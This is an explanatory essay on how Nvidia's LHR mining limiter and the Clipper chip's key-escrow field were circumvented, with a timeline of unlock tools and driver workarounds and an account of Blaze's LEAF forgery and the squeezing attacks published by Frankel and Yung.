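| RTX 3070 Ti | about 81 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 10 GB | about 98 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 Ti | about 120 MH/s |

This time outsiders tested the bypass. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. NiceHash's figure of 120 MH/s assumed aggressive overclocking, but the tester went no further because the card's memory had already reached 108 degrees Celsius. A 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 stayed at about 65 MH/s, as NiceHash had said it would. The Polish site Benchmark.pl, which PC Gamer cites, got 117 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti that had previously made 85 to 88. However, a couple of commenters said their RTX 3060 cards ran no faster.

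NBMiner's developers released their own full unlock, version 41.0, on 8 May. It also worked on Linux, so industrial miners could use it. The mining firm Kryptex (2022) built NBMiner's unlock into its own software the same day, so its customers only had to update two programs and tick a box.

2Miners ran the new NBMiner on three Windows rigs for 22 to 28 hours each. The cards held 115 to 118 MH/s throughout, and the first rig's log recorded no locks. 2Miners also calculated the speed from the number of valid results the pool received, which a mining program can't inflate. The first rig delivered 2,174 results in 22.35 hours, which corresponds to about 118 MH/s per card, with a random error of roughly 2%.

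NiceHash did not publish its method. Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, guessed that it wanted to make the limiter harder for Nvidia to fix, while KitGuru thought it wanted to keep the method from rival developers. If KitGuru was right, the secrecy gave NiceHash a one-day lead. NBMiner's developers either worked out the method overnight or, more plausibly, had nearly finished their own bypass before the public knew of any. No published evidence connects either unlock to the Lapsus$ theft.

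NebuTech's *NBMiner v41.0* told users to run the program with administrator rights and named one tested driver for each system, 512.15 for Windows and 510.60 for Linux. The August method had only paced the program's own calculations. Because the new unlock needed special rights and a particular driver, it probably interfered with the driver itself, perhaps by changing it in the computer's memory after it had loaded. A signature check at loading would not detect such a change. This is an inference from the requirements, and other explanations would fit them.

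The third version of the limiter held for another twelve days. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022), NiceHash released an update on 19 May that recovered 90% of full speed on the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. NBMiner's developers added a 90% unlock for the same two cards, which had been on sale for only about four months. Nvidia had improved the limiter enough to resist the full unlock, but its opponents now had more than a year's experience and a method they only had to adapt.

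### The repair that owners didn't install

Nvidia released a fix within three weeks, in driver 512.95. Mui reported in *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* that the YouTuber Juliano Caju tested the driver on an RTX 3060 with NBMiner and got 25 MH/s, compared with 46 on an earlier driver.

The repair seems to have worked technically. NBMiner's developers never listed a way around it. In their release notes, they wrote that the unlocker stopped working from Windows driver 512.95 and Linux driver 515 onward, and told users to avoid those versions. In October, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* measured 75 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti under driver 516.41 while mining Ethereum Classic, a separate currency whose algorithm is nearly identical to Ethereum's. That was well short of the card's full speed, which suggests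 that the limit was still active in the newer drivers.

The repair failed because miners didn't have to install it. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, told readers that they only had to stay on their old drivers to keep the full hash rate. In *Do not update your Nvidia driver, if you have graphic cards* (2022), published on 25 May, Kryptex told owners who had already updated to remove the new driver with a free clean-up tool, install 512.15 and switch on a performance setting. The card accepted the older driver because Nvidia's signature on it was still valid and neither the card nor the driver had rollback protection.

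Miners also gave up very little by refusing the update, since its main attraction was support for two games. Game support might have mattered to gamers who mined on the side, but it was irrelevant to people who used their cards only for mining.

At first, NBMiner's unlock was reliable only with the two drivers its developers had tested. NebuTech's *NBMiner v42.0* extended it to all earlier drivers, and T-Rex's developers also made their unlocker compatible with older ones, so even a miner who had ignored every update since buying the card could then unlock it.

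In March 2021, a reader asked under Smith's article what would stop miners from using an older driver without the limit. Smith replied that no such driver had existed for the RTX 3060 until Nvidia released 470.05 by mistake. The limiter needed no rollback protection as long as every signed driver for a card enforced the limit. Driver 470.05 broke this condition for the original RTX 3060, and the May 2022 unlock broke it for nearly all the other cards at once, because every driver Nvidia had released for them turned out to be vulnerable.

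Nvidia could have given newly made cards an ID that only repaired drivers recognised, as it did in May 2021. That would have protected the limit on new cards but left it broken on those already sold. Tom's Hardware thought this might not be worth the effort by then, because card prices were falling and Ethereum mining was nearing its end.

Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using miners. On 13 October TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Windows driver 522.25 no longer contained it, although the release notes didn't mention the change. A Reddit user had noticed when his RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s in an ordinary mining program. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* added that Linux driver 520.56.06 no longer had the limit either. In PC Gamer's test,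 the new driver raised Ethereum Classic mining speed from 75 MH/s to more than 103 MH/s, though mining was no longer profitable even at that speed.

### Why "about a year" depends on the starting point

The table shows the number of days since 25 February 2021, when the first RTX 3060 went on sale, and since 18 May 2021, when Nvidia announced the LHR cards. 2Miners measured the percentages for August to November on an RTX 3080 Ti.

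| Event | Date | Share of full Ethereum speed | Days from 25 Feb 2021 | Days from 18 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports leaked driver 470.05 | 15 Mar 2021 | About 100%, original RTX 3060 only, some set-ups | 18 | – |
| NBMiner 39.0 | 15 Aug 2021 | 67% | 171 | 89 |
| T-Rex 0.24.0 | 7 Oct 2021 | 73%, or about 30% plus a second coin | 224 | 142 |
| NBMiner 40.1 | 24 Nov 2021 | 72% | 272 | 190 |
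| NiceHash full unlock | 7 May 2022 | About 100%, first two versions | 436 | 354 |
| NBMiner full unlock | 8 May 2022 | About 100%, first two versions | 437 | 355 |
| Unlock of the third version | 19 May 2022 | 90% | 448 | 366 |
| Press reports Nvidia's removal of the limiter | 13 Oct 2022 | 100% | 595 | 513 |

People who say the limiter lasted about a year usually count from 18 May 2021 to 7 May 2022, which is 354 days. That is slightly too long for the newly limited cards, which didn't start shipping until late May. Counting from the first limited card gives 436 days, or just over fourteen months.

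Counting from May also leaves out the leaked driver. That is reasonable because the second version covered more cards, the reissued RTX 3060 had a new ID, and the leak exposed a mistake in Nvidia's release process without teaching anyone how to defeat the limiter. But a buyer of the original RTX 3060 could mine at full speed after 18 days, and Nvidia never managed to reverse that. Counting from May also leaves out the practice miners had gained since February on a similar limiter. So 354 days is a fair figure for how long a corrected version resisted outsiders, and 18 days for how long Nvidia kept its first version intact.

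For the full unlock, at least, the time taken is the same whether we count to the first public bypass or to the first usable tool. The people who found the bypass made mining software for a living, so they announced it by releasing a program that anyone could download.

A single date also doesn't show how much speed miners had already recovered. Suppose an owner could have run an RTX 3080 Ti from 18 May 2021, installed each better program on the day it came out and avoided the drivers that interfered. On 2Miners' figures, the card would have mined at 55% of full speed for 89 days, 67% for the next 53 and 73% for the remaining 212, an average of about 68% over the 354 days. The limiter would have reduced the card's mining capacity by about 32% instead of the 45% it could withhold, so the partial bypasses had removed more than a quarter of its effect before anyone released a full one.

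## How did the Clipper chip enforce key escrow?

The Clipper chip enforced key escrow by checking that each call came with a valid LEAF, the field containing the government's copy of the session key. This was a simpler task than that of Nvidia's limiter, which had to infer from a card's activity whether it was mining.

### The bargain

American law at the time treated encryption equipment as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze recalls that the government would not license encryption it couldn't break, which discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

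The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said that the chip's encryption was stronger than that of many commercial products, and that investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain its keys. Companies could choose whether to use it. At first, the White House promised only to consider export licences case by case. Ten months later, Harris (1994), in *Encryption -- Export Control Reform*, announced for the State Department that companies could export key-escrow products to most end users after an initial review. On the same day, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced that the system had become a voluntary federal standard. It also named NIST, the government's standards agency, and a division of the Treasury as the two agencies that would hold the keys.

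AT&T built the first Clipper product, a telephone security device that plugged in between a phone's handset and its base. The version it announced in 1992 encrypted calls with DES, the public standard cipher of the time. According to Blaze, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up the escrow system in response, and AT&T switched to Clipper after the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, at over $1,000 each. But AT&T's device probably hastened a plan that the NSA already had. John Podesta, an assistant to President Clinton, wrote in July 1993 that Mykotronx had received the contract to design the chip's logic in late 1991, and NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the concept had been in development for about five years.

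The government did not expect to catch every criminal this way. Podesta conceded that people determined to avoid wiretaps could buy other encryption, or encrypt their calls a second time with another device. *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Blaze, 1994) records an FBI representative saying, in roughly these words, that they expected to catch "only the stupid criminals". The NSA wanted to avoid supplying a strong cipher that criminals could easily use against the government. The usage limit was therefore fairly narrow. People could encrypt however they liked, but they could not use the government's new cipher without sending a LEAF.

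### The cipher and the chips

That cipher was Skipjack, which the NSA had designed. It encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits, using an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of a complex function. DES keys have 56 bits, so Skipjack has 2^24, or about 16 million, times as many possible keys. The government invited five outside experts to examine it. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, calculated that one processor of a Cray supercomputer would need more than 400 billion years to try every key. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. The reviewers found no faster attack, but they had only about five weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation.

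The NSA kept Skipjack's design secret. The government needed this secrecy to enforce escrow, because anyone who knew the design could have written a program that used Skipjack and left out the LEAF. Brickell and colleagues concluded that callers didn't need the secrecy, since the cipher would be just as hard to break if its design were public. The government didn't publish Skipjack until 24 June 1998 (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998).

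Until then, Skipjack was available only inside tamper-resistant chips, which VLSI Technology manufactured and Mykotronx programmed. The NSA thought the chips could be reverse-engineered, but its staff told Blaze and his colleagues that this would take the resources of a national laboratory, and that anyone with that much money could design an equally strong cipher. It is reasonable to argue that anyone able to do it would have had little reason to, but if one laboratory had done it and published the results, everyone would have had Skipjack.

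A more advanced chip, Capstone, had the same escrow system plus functions for agreeing on keys and signing messages. The NSA put it on a PCMCIA card, which slotted into a laptop, for encrypting email and files. Manufacturers could buy Clipper chips only for approved products, but the government planned to sell the cards off the shelf. The cards also had a documented software interface, so an owner could write programs that sent commands to the chip.

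### One call

To encrypt a call, two people with AT&T devices start it normally and then press a button. The devices exchange public values that let both of them, but not an eavesdropper, calculate the same 80-bit session key. Each device displays four characters derived from the key. The callers read these to each other to check that nobody in the middle has agreed on a separate key with each of them.

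Each device then passes the session key to its Clipper chip, which makes a LEAF. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the layout. Both worked on the system, Smid as manager of the escrow programme and Denning as one of the outside reviewers. The chip proceeds as follows:

1. It encrypts the session key with its unit key, an 80-bit key unique to that chip. The result is also 80 bits long.
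2. It adds its own 32-bit serial number.
3. It adds a 16-bit checksum.
4. It encrypts all 128 bits with the family key, which is the same in every chip.

Each device sends its LEAF down the line to the other, together with a 64-bit initialization vector, a starting value that the two chips need to synchronise their encryption. The two LEAFs contain the same session key, encrypted with different unit keys. The devices then digitise the callers' speech and encrypt it with the session key.

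The LEAF's only purpose is to let a third party listen. It is of no use to the callers, because both devices already have the session key before they make a LEAF, and neither can extract the key from the other's.

### Splitting the unit key

Mykotronx programmed the chips in a vault-like room, with officers from both escrow agencies present. For each chip, a workstation generated a random unit key and two components, each as long as the key. Combining the components with an operation called exclusive-or gives back the key. The operation compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, so 0110 and 1100 give 1010. Someone with only one component learns nothing about the key, because each bit of the missing component could be a 0 or a 1, so every unit key remains possible.

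Each agency took away disks holding one encrypted component for every chip and locked them in safes that took two people to open. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) had called for each agency to generate its component independently. In the system Denning and Smid describe, both agencies supplied random numbers, but one workstation calculated the complete keys, and the officers erased those keys at the end of the session. Having the complete keys on one workstation put users' privacy at risk, but it did not help anyone avoid escrow.

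The workers could write a unit key and a serial number into a chip only once. NIST told the senators that users might otherwise replace the unit key, making the copy in escrow useless.

The family key needed less protection, though the Justice Department and the FBI each held one component of it. According to NIST, someone who stole it could read only the serial numbers of the chips on a call. The session key would still be encrypted with the unit key.

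### A wiretap

Investigators needed a court order, which they took to the telephone company to get access to the line. If the conversation seemed to be encrypted, they fed it into a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board that held the family key. The processor decrypted the outer layer of each LEAF and displayed the serial number of the chip that had sent it.

The investigators then sent both escrow agencies a form giving the serial number of the suspect's chip, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government attorney also confirmed that the wiretap was authorised. The agencies did not see the court order, which a member of the Skipjack review told Blaze's group kept the agencies from learning which chip belonged to whom.

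In the 1994 version of the system, officers from both agencies carried their components to the investigators on disks. The government planned to automate this later and deliver the components within two hours. The rest was quick:

- The processor combined the two components into the unit key.
- It used the unit key to decrypt the session key from the LEAF.
- It used the session key to decrypt the conversation.

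The suspect's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a call, because both used the same session key. It could also decrypt every later call the suspect made with that chip, and calls investigators had recorded while waiting for the key. When the court order expired, investigators had to erase the unit key and confirm to both agencies that they had done so.

All of this required a genuine LEAF. If the LEAF was missing or false, investigators had no practical way to find the key to a call encrypted with Skipjack.

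### What the receiving chip checked

A sender could easily leave out the LEAF, because the sender's chip generated it but the device or program around the chip had to transmit it. The standard required equipment makers to ensure this, but that would not stop someone who wrote their own software. The designers therefore made the receiving chip enforce escrow. It would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid LEAF for the current session key. It took the LEAF and the initialization vector as one 192-bit value and rejected the whole value if the LEAF failed its check. Anyone who wanted to talk to an ordinary Clipper user had to send a LEAF that the user's chip would accept.

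The government kept the details of the check secret. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, investigated it by loading altered LEAFs into prototype PCMCIA cards that the NSA had given him. The cards rejected a LEAF if it was made for an earlier session key, if it was paired with the wrong initialization vector, or if any single bit had been changed. Blaze concluded that the checksum depended on the session key, the initialization vector and the other contents of the LEAF.

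This ruled out the easiest tricks, such as reusing an old LEAF or damaging the encrypted session key while leaving the rest intact. The sender also couldn't calculate a new checksum to match altered contents, because that required the family key and the secret checksum method, both locked inside the chip.

But the receiving chip had no way to check whether the LEAF contained the real session key. It could decrypt the outer layer with the family key, and it could test the checksum because it had the session key and the initialization vector. The remaining 112 bits were the serial number of an unfamiliar chip and 80 bits that were supposed to be the session key, encrypted with that chip's unit key. The receiver couldn't check those 80 bits because it didn't have the unit key it needed to encrypt the session key and compare the results. Giving every chip a copy of every other chip's unit key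 would have solved the problem, but then anyone who managed to open one chip could have decrypted everyone's calls.

So the receiver accepted any encrypted session key and any serial number, real or not, if the checksum matched. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a LEAF made of random bits had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

### Why the checksum had only 16 bits

A 32-bit checksum would have cut that chance to about one in 4.3 billion. In June 1994, after newspapers had reported Blaze's findings, NIST explained the choice of 16 bits in a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. The designers had weighed easy access for investigators, the effect on communications, the need for enough serial numbers for manufacturers, and the difficulty of defeating the LEAF.

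The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, and investigators needed it to decrypt calls in real time. The designers first planned a 25-bit serial number, enough for about 33 million chips. They lengthened it to 32 bits because, if several companies made chips, the number would also have to identify the manufacturer.

Phone and radio links sometimes corrupt data, and a single wrong bit in the LEAF would stop the receiving chip from decrypting the call. Companies therefore opposed any checksum. They eventually accepted one on the condition that the LEAF be no longer than 128 bits, which left 128 − 80 − 32 = 16 bits for the checksum.

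Cutting the seven extra bits from the serial number, leaving 25, would have made room for a 23-bit checksum in the same LEAF and made a random LEAF 128 times less likely to pass. The designers could also have taken room from the encrypted session key. Blaze suggested including only 64 bits of it and using the other 16 to lengthen the checksum to 32 bits. Investigators would then have had to find the missing bits by trial and error, which he estimated would add at most a few seconds with suitable hardware.

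According to the fact sheet, the designers knew that someone could search through the possibilities but considered 16 bits adequate for telephones, the first intended use. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* also said the designers had accepted this risk because a user would have to invest "substantial time and trouble". NIST had an obvious motive to present the weakness as a deliberate choice, but the argument was sound for AT&T's device, which had no external connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one didn't arrive quickly. The argument was much weaker for the PCMCIA card. The prototypes had the same 16-bit checksum, but an owner could test LEAFs from a computer and delay an email for an hour while the computer searched.

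## How was Clipper's escrow field circumvented?

In early 1994 Matt Blaze used one of the NSA's prototype PCMCIA cards to show that people could use Clipper's encryption and still deny investigators the session key. Two cooperating users could avoid sending the escrow field (LEAF) at all, and one user alone could send a forged LEAF that an ordinary user's chip would accept. Both were laboratory demonstrations, done when no widely used product relied on the card.

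### How Blaze got the card

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze recalls getting hold of two of AT&T's telephone devices. They were of little use for experiments because he would have had to remove the chip, work out what its pins did and build an interface to his computer. Then a group from the NSA visited Bell Laboratories, where he worked, to answer questions about Clipper. Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half in jest, whether they could post a summary online, and the NSA agreed. A week after they posted it, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with samples of the card. The NSA asked only that he try it out and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and let him publish his results.

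Blaze did all his experiments by plugging the card into a reader on a Sun workstation and writing programs that sent commands to the chip. He didn't open the chip, attack the Skipjack cipher or look for bugs in the prototype.

He wanted to know how the chip forced people to send a LEAF. The receiving chip required a valid LEAF, but it could check only what the receiver's computer gave it, not whether the LEAF had been sent over the line.

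### Two users who never send a LEAF

Both parties to a conversation have the session key, so the receiver's chip can make a valid LEAF for it. The receiver uses the chip to generate a new LEAF and initialization vector, then loads them back in. The chip accepts them, so the sender never has to transmit a LEAF. Blaze called this LEAF feedback.

One complication is that the receiver now has a different initialization vector from the sender. The chip generates the vector itself, and the checksum ties each LEAF to one vector, so the receiver can't load the sender's vector without the sender's LEAF. How much this matters depends on the cipher's mode, meaning the way it links one block of data to the next. In cipher block chaining, the receiver recovers each block of text as

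P(i) = D(C(i)) ⊕ C(i−1)

where C(i) is the encrypted block, C(i−1) is the one before it, D is decryption with the session key and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The first block has no predecessor, so the initialization vector takes its place. A wrong vector therefore spoils the first 64 bits and nothing else. The sender puts a dummy block at the start of the message, and the receiver throws it away. The same trick works in cipher feedback mode.

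The escrow field is harder to circumvent in output feedback mode. There the chip produces a stream of bits from the key and the vector and combines it with the text, so a wrong vector ruins the whole message. Users could rebuild the stream by encrypting one block at a time in the simplest mode, which needs no vector, but each 64-bit block took the card about 38 milliseconds. That is about 1,700 bits per second, and AT&T's device needed 4,800 for speech. Blaze found a faster method, in which the sender transmits the vector without the LEAF and the receiver's card reproduces the stream in cipher feedback mode. It took two calls to the card for any message the card could process at once.

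Users could also send the LEAF but hide it. When two computers agree on a secret over an open line, they usually end up with far more secret bits than the 80 that a Skipjack key needs, and users could mask the LEAF completely with 128 of the spare bits. The card didn't release these bits, so users would have to run a second key exchange in ordinary software. Blaze saw little point in encrypting the entire conversation with a second cipher, because a cipher strong enough to keep the government out would make Skipjack unnecessary.

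All these methods require modified software at both ends, and people who can arrange that can usually agree on some other encryption instead. Denning and Smid considered this kind of evasion "of less concern" for that reason. But it did give users Skipjack without escrow, which the government had meant to withhold. Blaze also pointed out that if modified devices outnumbered ordinary ones in some market, their users would lose little by being unable to communicate with ordinary devices.

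### Forging a LEAF for an ordinary partner

A user acting alone has to send a LEAF that the partner's chip accepts. Blaze considered a program that would send a bogus LEAF first, then a real one if the partner's chip rejected it. But that would expose every conversation with an ordinary user, and it wouldn't work for email, where nobody is there to respond.

His better method was to forge a LEAF by trial and error. One random LEAF in 65,536 passes the check, and the sender's own card can test them, because it has to check the LEAFs on incoming messages. The forgery goes as follows:

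1. The sender loads the session key into the card in the normal way.
2. A program generates 128 random bits and tries to load them as a LEAF.
3. If the card refuses, the program tries another 128 bits, and so on until the card accepts.
4. The sender transmits the accepted bits in place of the real LEAF.

The partner's chip makes the same check, so it accepts the forgery too. Investigators who decrypt the outer layer find a valid checksum, but the serial number and the 80 bits that should contain the session key are random.

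Investigators could not use a forged LEAF to decrypt a conversation, but they would probably realise that someone was evading escrow. There are about 4.3 billion possible serial numbers, so if the government had made a million chips, only about one forged LEAF in 4,300 would happen to carry the number of a real chip.

Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per trial. Communication with the card took up most of this, and he made no effort to speed it up. The average search therefore takes

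65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

Most searches are shorter than the average, because a few very long ones raise it. Half finish within n trials, where (1 − 1/65,536)^n = 1/2, which gives n ≈ 65,536 × ln 2 ≈ 45,400 trials, or about 29 minutes. About one search in 18 takes more than two hours. Blaze reported a delay of 30 to 50 minutes in his test program, but fewer than a fifth of searches should fall in that range, so I treat it as a rough estimate.

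Several cards can search at once, and using 60 cuts the average time to about 42 seconds. Blaze suggested that a user might borrow cards from colleagues' idle computers. Someone who wrote regularly to a few people could also choose session keys in advance and forge the LEAFs before they were needed. A caller couldn't forge them in advance, because both devices contribute to the key for a call, which makes it unpredictable.

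Blaze also looked for a faster attack. A forger can use any key that matches its LEAF, rather than one particular key. In many such problems, an attacker can collect two lists of values and look for a match between them, which takes roughly the square root of the usual number of trials, here 256. But the attacker has to see the values to compare them, and encryption under the family key hid the checksums. The card showed only whether it accepted a LEAF, so Blaze saw no obvious way to avoid the full search.

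To try the forgery, he wrote a simple program for storing encrypted files and a rogue version that forged the LEAFs. The two versions worked identically except for the delay, which users would hardly notice because the search ran in the background. He had no outside product to attack, but he expected that a rogue version of any email or storage program with an open protocol would be straightforward to build. He told readers to treat his measurements only as a proof of concept.

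The miners who probed Nvidia's limiter had the same advantage as Blaze. They could test as many guesses as they liked on their own devices, in private and at almost no cost.

### What repairs would have cost honest users

A longer checksum was the most direct repair. At 38 milliseconds a trial, the average search would take:

| Checksum | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
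| 23 bits | 3.7 days | 1.5 hours |
| 32 bits | 5.2 years | About a month |
| 64 bits | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

The checksum could have been 23 bits long if the designers had kept their original, shorter serial number. Even a 32-bit checksum would look safe only because the prototype was slow. Blaze thought more direct access to the chip might shorten the search by several orders of magnitude. If each trial took a thousandth of the time, one chip could forge a LEAF in about two days with a 32-bit checksum, or in 2.5 seconds with a 16-bit checksum.

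Lengthening the LEAF from 128 to 192 bits would have made room for 64 more bits of checksum, but it would probably have meant re-engineering the chips, the protocols and the products that used them. Blaze's alternative, to include less of the session key, would have kept the LEAF at 128 bits and slowed investigators only slightly. He told the *New York Times* that several simple changes would correct the flaw, but that the government would have to start the design over (Markoff, 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*).

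Slowing down the check would have been simpler. If the card took two seconds to check each LEAF, the average search would take 36 hours on one card. But every honest user would wait two seconds at the start of every call, and a forger could cut the search to 36 minutes by using 60 cards.

Limiting the number of failures looks much more effective. If a card destroyed itself after ten bad LEAFs, a forger would use up about 6,500 cards for each success. But an ordinary transmission error also produces a bad LEAF, and an enemy could cause one deliberately by adding noise to the line. Blaze thought such a limit would be hard to build reliably. Frankel and Yung made the same objection in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, a CRYPTO '95 paper. An attacker could flood a device with bad LEAFs until it shut down, so the device would be unsuitable for services that need to stay available, such as ambulances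 and the police. A longer delay after each bad LEAF would be less drastic, but an attacker could still use it to hold up honest users.

The NSA chose a failure limit for the production cards. Denning and Smid wrote that a counter could pause or lock the card after too many faulty LEAFs. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the NSA instead added a reset after ten bad LEAFs, which lengthened the average search by only 10%, to 46 minutes. This estimate implies that a reset takes about as long as a single trial. A longer reset would make the repair more effective. A search needs about 6,500 resets, so if each one took ten seconds, they would add 18 hours.

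None of these repairs affects two users who never send a LEAF. The chip could refuse its own LEAFs, but then people couldn't encrypt a file and later decrypt it on the same card. Cooperating users could also get around the refusal with a second card, using one to make LEAFs and the other to decrypt. Blaze listed only one measure that would stop both kinds of evasion, supplying the cards only to people trusted not to abuse them, but the government wanted the public to have them.

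### Attacks that needed no search

Frankel and Yung found that people could also misuse genuine LEAFs. They worked with two MYK-78T chips, the model in AT&T's telephone device, on a board that GTE Laboratories had built.

In what Frankel and Yung called a squeezing attack, a criminal reuses an honest person's LEAF. After a conversation with that person, the criminal has the session key, the initialization vector and the LEAF. A third party's chip will accept the LEAF if it comes with the same key and vector, but the criminal's own chip picks a new vector whenever it encrypts. In a successful test, Frankel and Yung got around this by running the chip in decryption mode, in which it accepts a vector from outside. They loaded the honest person's vector and LEAF and had the chip decrypt a string of zeros. In output feedback mode, this produces the stream of bits that the chip would combine with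 a message, and they combined it with their own message outside the chip.

Investigators could still decrypt such a conversation, but only by obtaining the honest person's unit key, which would expose that person's other calls. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal group running a paid telephone service to collect LEAFs from its callers. The attack is significantly limited because the criminal must reuse the old session key in the new conversation. Where both devices contribute to the key, as in AT&T's product, the third party must be an accomplice, and the users must be able to handle the key and the LEAF outside the sealed device.

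The second attack, self-squeezing, protects two cooperating users from investigators:

1. The users agree on a session key and calculate a second key from it with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
2. They encrypt their conversation with the first key but send LEAFs made for the second.
3. Before decrypting, each user replaces the incoming LEAF with one from their own chip, made for the first key.

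Investigators tapping the line would find a real serial number and a valid checksum. The escrow agencies would supply the right unit key, and the investigators would use it to recover the second key, but decrypting the conversation with that key would produce noise. If questioned, the users could say they had been testing their equipment. With Blaze's methods, investigators would instead see that the LEAF was missing or that its serial number was nonsense.

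Self-squeezing works in real time. Neither a longer checksum nor a failure limit would stop it, because the chips never receive a bad LEAF. Frankel and Yung suggested calculating each session key inside the sealed device from the identities of both users, which would prevent ordinary squeezing. To prevent self-squeezing, the devices would also have to authenticate every message, its sender and its receiver, which would require a great deal of extra processing. They tested reusing another chip's LEAF, but their paper only describes self-squeezing, as a procedure built on that reuse. Like LEAF feedback, self-squeezing needs two willing participants.

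### The government's reply

Markoff's story appeared on the front page on 2 June 1994. The NSA didn't dispute the flaw, and NIST issued a statement the same day, followed by a technical fact sheet later in the month. They correctly pointed out, as Blaze himself had written, that his methods didn't help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users. A user who sent no real LEAF was slightly safer, because a thief who stole the escrowed keys couldn't use them on that user's calls.

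In its fact sheet answering questions about the paper, NIST (1994) also said that the designers had fully understood such attacks when they designed the chip. This is easy to believe, since people with no access to the chip had come close to finding them. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with first observing publicly that a brute-force search might forge a LEAF, in a post to the sci.crypt discussion group on 27 January 1994. That was eight days before the government adopted the standard and thirteen days before the notice in the Federal Register (1994). In April, Ingle worked out from published facts that the receiving chip couldn't check the encrypted session key (*Clipper LEAF Holes?*, 1994).

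Ingle then supposed that any valid LEAF would work, even an old one. Metzger at first shared this view, but corrected it in June in *Faster way to deescrow Clipper won't work* (Metzger, 1994), after he learned from Blaze what the checksum covered. Outsiders could find the weak point by reasoning, but Blaze needed a card to establish details like this and to measure how long a search would take.

In CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), an unnamed NSA source called Blaze's paper "a major embarrassment for the program" and promised a fix. This doesn't contradict the fact sheet, since an agency can foresee a weakness and still be embarrassed when it is reported on a front page. But if the designers had understood the search, it is odd that the NSA gave Blaze prototype cards with no effective limit on failed attempts.

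The government's case was stronger for telephone calls. The NIST statement quoted Blaze's draft, which said that a search of 28 minutes was far too slow for setting up a call. AT&T's spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch that the finding concerned a proposed extension of the standard and that people using Clipper phones couldn't access the LEAF. This is right for one person with an unmodified AT&T device, which had no connection for testing LEAFs. Even with 60 cards and a suitable connection, a forger would have kept the other person waiting for most of a minute.

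However, the protection came from the device around the chip, so people who built their own equipment could avoid it. Frankel and Yung ran their experiment on the telephone chip itself, and self-squeezing involves no delay. The government's claim therefore holds for a lone forger using a standard phone, but not for two people who could get the chips and build their own phones.

The 28 minutes in NIST's statement differ from the 42 in Blaze's August paper, probably because the draft contained a mistake. Steve Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, a summary posted with Blaze's permission on 2 June, gave the average as 2^15 trials at 50 milliseconds each, or 28 minutes. An average of 2^15 trials would be correct for searching a list of 65,536 candidates with exactly one right answer. A forger trying random LEAFs has no such list and needs 2^16 trials on average, which would take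 55 minutes at 50 milliseconds each. Blaze's August paper used the right number of trials and a faster time for each. The median on those figures happens to be very close to 28 minutes. NIST's fact sheet gave the correct number of trials and said that the search would take less than an hour.

The strongest part of the reply was that criminals had easier options. Michael Smith, the NSA's director of policy, told Markoff that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would most likely choose something simpler, and NIST suggested using a device without escrow or adding a second layer of encryption. This argument is close to decisive against LEAF feedback and self-squeezing, because two people who have to install special software anyway might as well install a different cipher.

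It works less well against the forged LEAF, which needs no cooperation from the other person. A forger could write to a bank or business that used ordinary escrowed equipment, and that equipment would decrypt the message as usual, which it couldn't do with a private cipher. Forgery would have become more useful as more people used Clipper devices, because a forger could have communicated with more of them.

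The reply also assumed that few people would take the trouble. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, told Markoff that the government was counting on this. He gave the example of Oliver North, an aide in the Reagan administration who was intelligent and careful about security but overlooked the back-up tapes of his email, which investigators later obtained. Blaze answered that only one person had to take the trouble. A programmer could write a modification and distribute it over the internet, and other people could install it with little or no skill, as they already did with programs that removed copy protection. A phone is harder to modify than a program, so this argument, too, applies mainly to the card.

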